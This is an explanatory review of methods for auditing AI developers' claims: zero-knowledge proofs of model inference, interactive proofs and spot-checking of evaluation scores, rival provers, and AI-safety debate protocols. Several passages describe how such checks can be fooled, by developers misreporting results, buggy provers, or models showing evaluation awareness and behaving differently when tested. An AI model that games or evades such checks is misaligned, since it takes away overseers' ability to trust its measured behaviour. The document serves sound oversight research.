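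The number format is another limit. Providers usually run models with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can depend on the chip and the software. Anthropic's researchers took a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and converted it to use integers, but the speed comparison used a version with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The same model will sometimes choose a different token when it is served in a different format, so an honest provider could be unable to prove its answer. To avoid this, the provider would have to serve exactly the version that the proof covers, and an auditor would have to test that version too.

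The tests also assumed that the provider always outputs the token the committed model scores highest, and each proof showed that it had done so. Commercial services often pick at random among several likely tokens instead, so that answers vary. A proof for such a service would also have to show that the provider drew its random numbers honestly. Otherwise, the provider could try many draws and keep the answer it liked best.

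The proof comes after the answer, so it can't protect the first user who receives a tampered reply. This matters less to an auditor, who can wait for the proof. A bigger obstacle is that no one has adopted FlashProve. Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab has plans to deploy it, and Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

### Cheaper schemes with weaker guarantees

Until recently, the amount of computation needed for full proofs was a strong argument for accepting weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, and proposes a lighter kind of proof. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* page, which reviews research on verification, the gap between proving and running a model has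 historically been many orders of magnitude but has been closing over the past two years.

CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, requires a provider serving an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) to commit to its computations as it runs them and answer an audit of them later. The researchers present it as a compromise between statistical fingerprinting, which a provider can fool, and zero-knowledge proofs, which they think require too much computation for everyday service.

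An auditor with its own copy of the weights can also repeat some of the computation. In TOPLOC (Hagemann et al., 2025), the provider attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations to each answer. The auditor recomputes the activations and checks that they match, allowing for small differences between chips. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the auditor can process the finished text all at once. In experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Experiments can't rule out a cleverer forgery, but a sound zero-knowledge proof would.

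Developers of closed models won't share the weights, which rules out this method for most outside auditors. An embedded evaluator could still use it inside the company by rerunning a sample of logged public queries on the weights it tested. The evaluator would need to trust the logs, but not the developer's claim about which model produced the answers.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) takes a different approach, based on techniques that let a party compute on data it can't read. Both techniques it considers add substantial overhead. One divides the work among several parties, who spend much of the time communicating. The paper notes that each technique is open to different attacks, so the auditor's assurance depends on which one the provider uses.

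Zero-knowledge systems also differ in what the auditor must trust. Some require a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret random numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents a system that avoids this step, and systems built only on hash functions generally avoid it too. Before accepting a proof, an auditor should ask about any trusted setup, particularly one run by the developer.

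### From one answer to a whole evaluation

The safety claim in an audit is usually a score on hundreds or thousands of questions, so a proof about one answer does little to verify it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (South et al., 2024) introduced verifiable evaluation, in which the developer commits to the weights, runs them on a test set and publishes a proof of the result. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover, and FlashProve uses the same kind. Later, a user can challenge the service to show that an answer came from the committed weights, which links the test to the deployed model.

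South and colleagues demonstrated this on small models, including simple neural networks, image classifiers and transformers, the type of network behind language models. FlashProve makes it conceivable for much larger ones. At the speed Anthropic's researchers measured, proving the answers to 1,000 short test questions would take one H100 about 2.6 hours, and checking the proofs one by one would take the auditor about 4.7 hours. The auditor would also have to grade the answers. Whether a developer can prove an overall failure rate without proving every answer is a separate question in the theory of checking evaluations.

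Proofs could also support claims that a search found nothing. 孙 describes an example from Anthropic's announcement, in which a provider proves that a model spent at least a million tokens examining a software change without finding a vulnerability. At 39 reply tokens per second, the proof would take about seven hours on one H100, although the provider would have to split the search into pieces of at most 1,024 tokens. This would be better evidence than a developer's statement that it looked. But a developer could run several searches and publish only the ones that found nothing, and the proof would not show that the search was a good one.

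### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows which weights produced an answer, but not that the answer is safe, that the test questions were fair or that the grader scored the answer correctly. A developer could commit to a dangerous model, test it on harmless questions and prove that it produced every answer. The proof also doesn't solve evaluation awareness, in which a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

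The deployed system also includes more than the model's weights. The same weights can behave differently under a different system prompt, and a verifier has to know the complete input to check FlashProve's proof. If the developer keeps its system prompt secret, the auditor needs another way to confirm that the audit and the deployment used the same one. Filters and routing would need separate checks. When Anthropic's safeguards send a flagged question from Fable 5.2 to an older model, a proof tied to Fable's weights can't cover the reply. The developer would need a commitment for each model, and the auditor would still have to find out when the system uses each one.

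Proof that a company ran some computations does not rule out that it ran others. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs of inference to check that a company's chips are serving approved models. But 孙 notes that these proofs show only that the reported work took place, and that the company could be training another model at the same time.

All of this assumes that the software is correct. That assumption failed in a case unrelated to AI, after Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had an unusually efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common form of encryption. In April 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits exploited several bugs in Google's prover code to produce a proof of an even better result, without any advance in quantum computing (*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google's scientific claims were unaffected, but until the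 company fixed the code, a valid-looking proof did not guarantee that the prover had such a circuit.

Anthropic tried to reduce this risk for FlashProve, partly because its model Claude helped build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

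Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match, and that someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check that they express the intended claims. The prover has no formal verification. In principle, a faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, though it might leak information about the weights. But in Google's case, the bugs that let a false claim through were in the prover's code, which is a reason for caution. An auditor relying on such a proof should run the slower verifier at least on a sample, and have someone independent review the code and the Lean statements before the first audit.

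## Can an auditor check the developer's evaluation without repeating it?

An auditor could verify a score on thousands of questions by running the whole evaluation again. Theorists have been working out when an auditor can do much less work and still reject a false claim, no matter what the developer does.

### Is the model as good as it could be?

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who offers a model for $1,000,000 and advertises 80 percent accuracy. The buyer can check the 80 percent with a few thousand test questions. But to decide whether 80 percent is good, the buyer also has to know how accurate such a model could be.

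Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, call this harder problem PAC verification. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. The two parties agree on a class of models H, such as all decision rules of a certain form. L(h) is the loss of a model h, here the share of cases it gets wrong, and L(H) is the lowest loss that any model in the class can reach. The prover offers a model h, and the verifier should accept it only if

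L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. An honest prover must succeed with high probability, and a dishonest one must have very little chance of getting a worse model accepted.

The verifier can estimate L(h), the model's loss, by testing. L(H), the lowest loss achievable in the model class, is much harder to estimate because it depends on every model in the class. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, a loss of 15 percent could be excellent or very poor, depending on L(H). A proof that the seller ran the training computation correctly would not show that the model is good, since correct training on skewed data can still produce a bad model.

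For some classes, the prover can supply evidence about L(H) that is easy to check. Suppose the class contains every rule that approves loan applicants above some cutoff on a credit score, and the seller claims that no cutoff has a loss below 15 percent. As evidence, the seller points to two groups, each 15 percent of past applicants. People in the first group scored below 600 and repaid their loans, and people in the second scored above 600 and defaulted. Any cutoff of 600 or more wrongly rejects the whole first group, and any lower cutoff wrongly approves the whole second group. The buyer only has to confirm the sizes of the two groups, which takes a modest sample.

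If the rule has d separate cutoffs, such as one for each type of loan, the seller supplies d such pairs of groups. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the number of samples the verifier needs to check all the pairs together grows roughly as √d, while the number needed to learn good cutoffs grows as d. When d rises from 100 to 10,000, the verifier's sample grows about tenfold and the learner's a hundredfold. The accepted model's loss may be up to twice the best possible, plus ε, which is a somewhat weaker guarantee than the definition above.

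The saving can't be much larger than this in general. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) proves that the verifier always needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples, where d now stands for a standard measure of how flexible the class is. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which verifying takes about as many samples as learning.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that the verifier can use far fewer examples for some special classes of rules. If a rule depends on only k of a record's features, the verifier needs on the order of 2ᵏ examples, however many features the record has. The paper also shows that the problem becomes trivial if the honest prover has unlimited resources, because a constant number of labelled examples is then enough for any class. A useful protocol therefore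 has to keep the work feasible for the honest developer as well as the auditor.

All these classes are far simpler than a language model. Safety claims are also more often about a rate, and seldom about a model being the best possible. An auditor can check a rate without knowing what other models could achieve.

### Spot-checking a reported average

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study claims about rates. In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier examines only a small part of a large object and is required to reject a claim only if it is far from true. Here the object is the list of results the model would get on every possible input.

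The auditor sets two distances from the claimed rate, ε_c and ε_f. It should accept the claim if the true rate is within ε_c and reject it if the true rate is more than ε_f away. The tolerance gap is g = ε_f − ε_c. Suppose a developer claims that 80 percent of its model's answers are useful, and the auditor wants to accept the claim if the true rate is 80 percent and reject it if the true rate is 77 percent or less. The gap is then 0.03. If the true rate is 78 or 79 percent, the auditor may accept or reject the claim.

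The simplest protocol has four steps, with constant factors left out:

1. The auditor draws about 1/g² inputs at random and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them, grades the answers and reports every result.
3. The auditor rejects if the average of the reported results is too far from the claim.
4. The auditor picks about 1/g of the inputs at random, evaluates those itself, and rejects if any result differs from the report.

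To report a false average, the developer has to falsify enough entries that a random check will probably find one. Suppose the true rate is 77 percent, the developer receives 4,800 inputs, and the auditor accepts a reported average of 79 percent or more. In a typical sample, 3,696 answers are useful. To reach 79 percent, the developer has to report 3,792, so it must mark at least 96 useless answers as useful, which is 2 percent of the list. It has to choose them without knowing which entries the auditor will check. If the auditor checks 300, the chance that it misses every false entry is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent.

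Cheating is easier when the sample happens to overstate the true rate. When the true rate is 77 percent, about one sample in 20 will contain at least 78 percent useful answers. At 78 percent, the developer has to falsify only 1 percent of the list to reach the required 79 percent, and 300 checks miss all of those entries with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Averaged over all samples, this developer's false claim passes a little more than 1 percent of the time. An honest developer with a true rate of 80 percent fails about 4 percent of the time, because its sample average falls below 79 percent by chance.

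An auditor working alone would need about 2,000 evaluations to distinguish 80 percent from 77 percent with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction. With the developer's help, it would need 300. The total work more than doubles, but the developer does 94 percent of it.

The table gives the same calculation for other claims. In each case the auditor accepts reports that miss the claim by up to a third of the gap.

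| Claim, and the rate to reject | Auditor alone | Developer's evaluations | Auditor with the developer's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% useful, against 70% | 200 | 510 | 90 |
| 80% useful, against 77% | 2,000 | 4,800 | 300 |
| 80% useful, against 79% | 17,600 | 40,400 | 900 |
| 1% harmful, against 4% | 260 | 1,040 | 300 |

For the 80 percent claims, the auditor saves more as the gap g narrows, because the work of evaluating the model alone grows as 1/g², while the number of spot checks grows only as 1/g. These figures use the bell-curve approximation. Couteau and colleagues instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about 39,000 developer evaluations for the second row.

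An auditor could apply the same idea to an evaluation that already exists. If OpenAI handed over every result from its simulation of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks, an auditor who reran 300 randomly chosen tasks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false result if 1 percent were false. But the auditor would not have chosen the original tasks, so this would check only the model's performance on OpenAI's list.

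The last step of the protocol also works only if the same model answers both times. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could recognise the 300 repeated inputs and return better answers to those whose results it had misreported. Proofs of inference for those 300 answers would prevent this. The parties would also have to fix the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words, or an honest developer could fail the check because the model answered differently the second time.

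### Why rare harms are different

In the last row of the table, the developer's help doesn't reduce the auditor's work. The gap is again three percentage points, so the auditor still needs 300 spot checks. But direct testing is much easier than in the earlier rows, because a measured rate varies much less from sample to sample when the true rate is near zero than when it is 80 percent. The auditor can evaluate 260 answers and accept the claim if no more than five are harmful. This gives the wrong verdict about 5 percent of the time, whether the true rate is 1 or 4 percent.

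A larger developer sample would help a little. If the sample were huge, random variation would nearly vanish, and a developer with a false claim would have to falsify almost 3 percent of its list. The auditor would then need about 100 checks for either claim. Working alone, it would need 20 times as many for the 80 percent claim, but only 2.6 times as many for the 1 percent claim.

If the developer claims that its model gives no harmful answers at all, spot-checking doesn't save even that many tests. Couteau and colleagues point out that the number of direct tests then grows only as 1/g, and by the rule of three it is about 3/g. Spot-checking takes at least as many, because a developer whose model gives harmful answers at rate g can report that every answer was harmless, and the auditor needs about 3/g checks to find one that wasn't. The report therefore doesn't reduce the 3 million tests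 needed to rule out a harm that occurs once in a million answers.

The method is therefore most useful for mid-range rates, such as how often a model is accurate, is helpful, or refuses borderline requests. It is much less useful for checking claims about rare and severe harms, which an auditor working alone is least able to verify.

### Where the test inputs come from

So far the auditor has drawn the inputs itself, and no protocol can spare it much of that work if the inputs have to come from real use. Couteau and colleagues prove that for mid-range rates the auditor must draw a number of fresh inputs on the order of 1/g², however much the developer helps and however long the two interact.

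To see why, suppose the model answers easy requests well and hard ones badly. In one population of users, 80 percent of requests are easy, and in another, 74 percent are. A developer whose model serves the second population can send the auditor exactly the messages an honest developer would send about the first. Evaluating the model can't show which population it serves, because the model is the same in both cases. The auditor can find out only by drawing enough requests itself.

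In the 80 percent example, the protocol even increases the number of inputs the auditor has to collect, from 2,000 to 4,800. If each input costs $1 to collect and each evaluation costs $10, the developer's help still reduces the auditor's total cost from $22,000 to $7,800. If inputs and evaluations cost the same, working alone is cheaper.

#### Chosen seeds and public randomness

The auditor can avoid this work with chosen-seed sampling, which Couteau and colleagues call gray-box sampling. A public program turns a random string, the seed, into a test input. Both parties can run the program on any seed, so the auditor only has to generate the inputs it checks. In the example, it generates 300 inputs instead of 4,800.

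Many auditors can also share one evaluation. The parties first fix the model, the generator, the grading rules and a method for turning a public random value into seeds. They then wait for a value that nobody can predict or control, such as a lottery result, and use it to generate the test set. The developer evaluates the model on this set once, and any auditor can later reconstruct the set and spot-check the results. Twenty auditors working alone on the 80 percent claim would need 40,000 evaluations in total. With a shared test set, the developer runs 4,800 and each auditor runs 300, for a total of 10,800.

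The same test set can support several claims if the parties choose the grading rules before the inputs are drawn. The number of inputs required grows with the logarithm of the number of claims. By the paper's formula, ten claims need about 1.6 times as many inputs as one, and a hundred need about 2.2 times as many. The developer can reuse the model's answers but still has to pay for any new human grading. If auditors share a test set, an unlucky draw misleads all of them at once.

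Although the test set is public, each auditor must privately choose which entries to spot-check and reveal them only after the developer has reported its results. Otherwise the developer could report the results for those entries truthfully and falsify others.

The parties must also fix the model before the draw, for example with a cryptographic commitment to the weights. Couteau and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover a developer who can change the model after learning the test set, and they leave that problem to other methods.

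#### Synthetic inputs and real use

A certificate based on generated inputs covers only the distribution that the generator produces. Let τ be the total variation distance between the generated and real inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The model's rate in real use can differ from its rate on generated inputs by up to τ. If τ is 0.05, a model with a certified rate of 80 percent might be useful only 75 percent of the time, and a three-point tolerance gap would serve little purpose because the possible error is larger than the gap.

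Certified rates are less reliable for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the generated inputs and τ is only 0.01. Under the paper's bound, the model's rate for that group in real use could still differ from the certified rate by up to 22 percentage points.

The protocol does not measure τ, and Couteau and colleagues warn that measuring it may itself take many samples. Spot checks also do not help detect Srivastava's rare triggers or evaluation awareness, because the developer and the auditor would see the same good behaviour on the same inputs.

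### When the judges disagree

In the basic protocol, the auditor rejects the developer's report if a single mismatch turns up. That is reasonable when a computer grades the answers by a fixed rule. But people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and so do the models that sometimes judge in their place. If the developer's judges and the auditor's judges disagree on 2 percent of answers, 300 spot checks will produce six mismatches on average, and an honest developer will pass only about 0.2 percent of the time.

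Couteau and colleagues therefore include a bound on disagreement, κ. For yes-or-no judgments, κ is the largest share of answers on which the two sets of judges may differ. For scores between 0 and 1, they let the judges differ by any amount on a share ρ of answers and by up to γ on the rest, which gives κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. Their protocol works when g > 2κ.

The factor of two arises because the judges can differ in either direction. Suppose the auditor's judges consider 12 percent of answers harmful, and the two panels disagree on up to 3 percent of answers. The developer's judges may have found as few as 9 percent harmful or as many as 15 percent. The auditor's own evaluations look the same in both cases, and a developer whose judges found 15 percent can act exactly like one whose judges found 9 percent, so no protocol can distinguish the two. With κ = 0.03, the auditor therefore can't enforce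 a gap smaller than six points. Couteau and colleagues prove this limit for yes-or-no judgments and nearly the same limit for scores.

#### A worked case for harm

Suppose a developer claims that its judges rated 10 percent of the model's answers to hostile prompts as harmful, and the auditor wants to reject a rate of 16 percent or more. If the judges always agreed and the developer evaluated a very large sample, the auditor would need about 50 spot checks. An auditor working alone would need about 330 evaluations.

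If the panels disagree on 2 percent of answers, an honest report will fail to match the auditor's judgments on up to 2 percent of answers, and a report that hides a rate of 16 percent will fail to match on at least 4 percent. Distinguishing these two mismatch rates takes about 760 checks, even with a very large developer sample. Working alone, the auditor would have to distinguish a rate of 12 percent among its own judgments from one of 14 percent, which takes about 3,050 evaluations. The developer's help still reduces the auditor's work, but this small amount of disagreement has multiplied the number of checks by about 15. At 3 percent disagreement, the gap between the two mismatch rates disappears.

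In general, the auditor's work grows as g/η² and the developer's as 1/η², where η = g − 2κ is the part of the gap left after accounting for disagreement. The constants in the paper's guarantee are so large that, for the case with 2 percent disagreement, its formula gives about 19,700 checks, more than the auditor would need working alone. An auditor would need a tighter analysis before using this protocol.

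The protocol also doesn't require the developer to send its whole list of judgments. The developer states the total for the list, then the total for each half. The auditor picks a half at random, the developer splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one answer remains. The auditor's judges then evaluate that answer. If the developer has inflated the average by 4 percentage points, each descent to a single answer has at least a 4 percent chance of ending in a mismatch or an inconsistent total, however the developer spreads the inflation. For a list of 4,800 answers, a descent takes at most 13 splits. The auditor repeats the descent many times and rejects if the mismatch rate exceeds g/2, which is 3 percent here.

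When judges give scores, small differences on every answer can add up to the whole tolerance. A variant of the protocol counts a mismatch only if two scores differ by more than γ. In an example where the scores may differ by 0.1 on every answer and η is 0.01, the variant reduces the number of checks the auditor needs by a factor of about 20. Couteau and colleagues found the variant themselves and used Claude Fable 5.1 to help analyse it.

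The result describes the average that the developer's judges would give. An auditor who trusts only its own judges can conclude that their average lies within κ of the developer's. The protocol assumes the bound κ without testing it, so the auditor needs separate evidence for it. If the real disagreement is larger than κ, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Which claims are averages

Many familiar measures are averages of a yes-or-no rule, or simple combinations of a few such averages. Accuracy is the average of a rule that marks whether each answer is correct. The rate of harmful or useful answers is also a single average, and so is robustness, if it means how often a model changes its answer when the question is slightly reworded.

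To check an average score, the parties first convert each rating into a pass or fail. Suppose judges rate answers from 0 to 5. For each answer, the parties draw a random whole number from 1 to 5, and the answer passes if its rating is at least that number. An answer rated 3 passes for three of the five possible numbers, so the expected share of answers that pass is the average rating divided by 5.

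Fairness claims usually compare a rate across groups. The approval rate for women, for example, is the share of all applicants who are women and approved, divided by the share who are women. Comparing it with the rate for men takes four averages, two for each group. A stricter standard called equalized odds compares the groups separately among people with good outcomes and people with bad outcomes, which takes eight averages.

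Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this at 70 percent confidence, an auditor needs two averages. The first is the share of all answers given with 70 percent confidence, and the second is the share of all answers that are both given with 70 percent confidence and correct. The second should be 0.7 times the first.

Claims about small groups take more work to check. If a group makes up 5 percent of the records, a change of two percentage points in its approval rate changes the share of all records that are approved members of the group by only 0.1 points. The tolerance has to be 20 times narrower, so the auditor needs roughly 20 times as many spot checks. The auditor can avoid these extra checks if the generator can produce records from that group directly.

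Worst-case claims do not reduce to averages in this way. A certificate that rewording rarely changes a model's answers does not show whether an attacker can find a wording that does. Nor can a certified average establish that a model never helps with a weapon. Even for a rate, the protocol certifies only the number the grading rule produces, so a poor rule leads to a valid certificate for an uninformative figure.

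### How far interaction can help

As g shrinks, the number of evaluations needed for spot-checking grows nearly as slowly as is possible under any protocol. Couteau and colleagues prove that for mid-range rates the auditor always needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations. With fewer, it would probably miss every input on which a bad model differs from a good one, and the developer could act as if it had the good one. They also prove that the auditor and developer together need on the order of 1/g² evaluations, because an auditor working alone needs that many to distinguish the two rates, and it could run any protocol alone by playing both parts.

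These results describe how the work grows as the gap narrows, but they leave a wide range for any particular audit. For 80 against 77 percent at 5 percent error, the lower bound is 72 fresh inputs, while the protocol's formula gives about 39,000.

An honest developer must also accept some risk that a true claim will be rejected. Couteau and colleagues show that a protocol that never rejects a true mid-range claim has to evaluate a fixed share of all possible inputs, which is infeasible for a language model.

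*Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (Caro, Eisert and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit on what a weak verifier can gain from a strong but untrusted prover. The theorem covers tasks where the verifier must distinguish one known acceptable case from many unacceptable ones. If the verifier could work out for itself what an honest prover would send in the acceptable case, interacting with the prover doesn't reduce the number of queries the verifier needs.

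To prove this, suppose an interactive protocol exists, and let the verifier play both roles, writing the prover's messages as if the acceptable case were true. If it is true, these are an honest prover's messages, so by completeness the verifier will probably accept. If it isn't, they are a dishonest prover's messages, so by soundness the verifier will probably reject. The verifier can therefore probably reach the right answer alone, with the same number of queries as in the protocol.

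The same argument explains why spot-checking can't help with a claim of no harmful answers. An auditor already knows that an honest developer would report "harmless" for every input, so it learns nothing from receiving the list. The theorem doesn't apply to a claim that 80 percent of answers are useful, because different models can meet it with different sets of useful answers, so the auditor couldn't write the honest report without evaluating the answers.

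Much of the paper by Caro and colleagues concerns quantum data, but the theorem also covers ordinary data when the prover has better access than the verifier. In one example, each record is a string of n bits with a label. The label may be random, or it may depend on whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd. Someone who sees individual records can find the pattern from a number of records proportional to n. A verifier who can ask only for approximate statistics needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, even with help from a prover who has seen the records. An auditor who receives only summary statistics may be unable to check some claims, no matter how many questions the developer answers.

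## Does a second, rival expert help a weak auditor?

When the developer is the only expert, the auditor has to spot-check its results at random, because nobody will point out which ones are false. A second expert who wants to expose the developer will point out a false result, and the auditor then has to check only that one.

In the earlier example, an auditor needed about 2,000 evaluations alone, or 300 with the developer's help, to tell whether 80 or 77 percent of answers were useful. Now suppose the developer and a rival each grade the same 2,000 answers by a fixed rule. If all their grades match, the auditor accepts them. If not, the auditor grades one disputed answer itself and accepts all the grades from whichever party graded that answer correctly. As long as at least one of the two is honest, the auditor gets a correct set of grades by grading at most one answer.

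A rival can also help the auditor check a claim that a model never gives harmful answers, a case where the developer's own report did not reduce the auditor's work. If the rival runs 3 million tests and finds a failure, the auditor can confirm it with one query, though someone still has to pay for those tests.

### Choosing the better of two models

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) works out what a weak verifier can learn from two competing provers when only one is honest. The main task is to choose the better of two models. The paper gives the example of protein-prediction models like AlphaFold. To find out which of two such models is right about how some proteins interact, researchers may have to make and image the proteins, so each correct answer is expensive.

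As before, L(h) is the share of inputs that a model h gets wrong. L(best) is the lower of the two models' losses. With high probability, the auditor must choose a model h for which

L(h) ≤ α × L(best) + η,

whatever the dishonest prover does. The auditor tolerates a multiplicative error of α and an additive error of η. The simplest protocol sets α = 1 and has four steps:

1. The auditor draws about 1/η² inputs at random, leaving out constant factors, and sends them to both provers.
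2. Each prover reports the correct answer for every input.
3. If the reports differ, the auditor finds the correct answer to one disputed input itself, and uses the report of the prover who was right.
4. The auditor runs both models on the inputs and chooses the one that made fewer mistakes.

Suppose each model predicts whether two proteins bind, and the auditor wants 95 percent confidence of choosing a model within five percentage points of the better one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of about 2,400 protein pairs is enough. An auditor working alone would need to run 2,400 laboratory experiments, while an auditor with two provers needs to run at most one. But each prover has to know all 2,400 answers, so the total number of experiments could double.

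#### Very small differences

The additive protocol helps little when both models are very good. Suppose one errs once in a million inputs and the other twice, never on the same input. The models disagree on three inputs in a million, and the better model is right on two of them. About 25 random disagreements are enough to identify the better model with 95 percent confidence, but an auditor sampling ordinary inputs would need about 8 million to find that many.

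Canetti and colleagues show how the provers can supply the inputs on which the models disagree. The auditor picks a random position in an ordered list of all these inputs and asks which input is there. To check the reply, the auditor needs to know how many disagreements come before that input. One prover states this total and the totals for each half of the input space. The other prover names a half whose total is false, and they repeat the process on that half until one input remains, which the auditor checks. For a trillion possible inputs, this takes 40 rounds.

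With a single prover, Couteau and colleagues needed many random descents of this kind. A rival who knows the true totals can always choose a half that contains the lie, so one descent is enough.

With this method, the auditor can choose a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the better model's, for any ε above zero. The auditor needs to query the ground truth only once, and the amount of communication grows with 1/ε² and polynomially with d, the number of bits in an input. For loss measures that count some mistakes as worse than others, the guaranteed factor is 3 + ε.

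#### What the provers pay

An honest prover may have to run both models on all 2ᵈ possible d-bit inputs to know the totals. At a million inputs per second, this takes 13 days for 40-bit inputs and about 36,500 years for 60-bit inputs. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 60 bits is less than four tokens of text.

Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol avoids this much computation. If each model answers "yes" on just one secret input, a prover that can only query the models must try a large share of all inputs to find it. Reading the models' code doesn't help in general either, because a protocol with any purely multiplicative guarantee could be used to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem that computer scientists believe takes exponential time. The provers can be efficient in special cases, such as two loan models that each depend on ten known yes-or-no features.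 Together these have at most 20 features, or about a million combinations. For language models, only the protocols that allow some additive error look practical.

The auditor must also be able to get the correct answer for any input it chooses and to look up how probable any input is. If it lacks either ability, it needs on the order of 1/η samples, however much the provers help. Nobody can look up the probability of a user's next prompt, so when a claim is about real use, the auditor still has to collect inputs, even with a rival prover.

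Finally, each question must have one fixed correct answer. If two honest experts disagree on 2 percent of judgments about harm, their lists of 2,000 answers will differ in about 40 places. An auditor who settles one of these differences at random and then trusts the winner completely may accept a dishonest expert's list.

### Debate

Researchers in AI safety have studied rival experts mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In an early experiment, competing agents raised an image classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when it saw only six pixels.

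Irving and colleagues also compared debate with direct judging in theory. A judge with limited time who judges answers directly can handle only problems whose solutions they could check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take far too long for the judge to follow.

With a technique called cross-examination, the judge may have to read very little. Suppose a computation has a million steps, each combining two earlier values. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more for the two inputs and the result. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough for any computation with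 s steps of this kind.

Perfect debaters don't exist, so later work limits how much computation an honest debater needs. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras design protocols that keep this amount feasible, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgment the same number of times however long the task is. But the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that people could in principle check step by step.

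Brown-Cohen and colleagues use two provers because central theorems about single provers don't hold when the computation depends on human judgments that nobody can write as a program. But a rival prover may not always be necessary, because *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives single-prover protocols for some of these computations.

#### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob can lose a debate even when he knows that Alice is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. Bob can use a quick test to establish that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false. But he can't tell which one without finding a factor, which is infeasible for some numbers.

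*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. He gives each of Alice's claims a probability, and Alice has to pick one of those probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If Bob gives each range a 10 percent chance of containing a factor, and Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't expect to gain much by challenging him. An unsupported claim therefore fails even if nobody can find the flaw. In an audit, a rule like this would put the burden of proof on the developer.

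The paper proves that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest prover, using computing power not much greater than the prover's. An honest prover can win, but only if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of 100 steps fails has ρ = 100.

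Many safety arguments are fragile, because a single exception refutes a claim that a model never does something. The protocol may reject such an argument even when it is true. The estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The current guarantee dates from a July 2026 revision, which corrected the original main theorem because it had defined stability incorrectly.

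### Do weak judges reach the truth?

The theorems assume that the judge settles the last narrow point correctly, which may be harder than it sounds. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their combined verdicts were unreliable.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained language models to play both roles in a prover-verifier game. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether programs met their specifications, and the provers were copies of the stronger GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle planted bug. Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. Questioning one prover, or two provers separately, raised accuracy most, by about 11 percent. Questioning two separately also left the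 fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. Debate raised accuracy less at first, but a change in the training greatly reduced the share of programs misjudged every time.

A second expert can make the auditor's job harder. On a simpler task, deciding whether two small networks of points have the same structure, a verifier with one prover learned to answer almost perfectly, and neither debate nor two separate provers brought any improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to a simple questioning strategy that is harder to learn with two provers.

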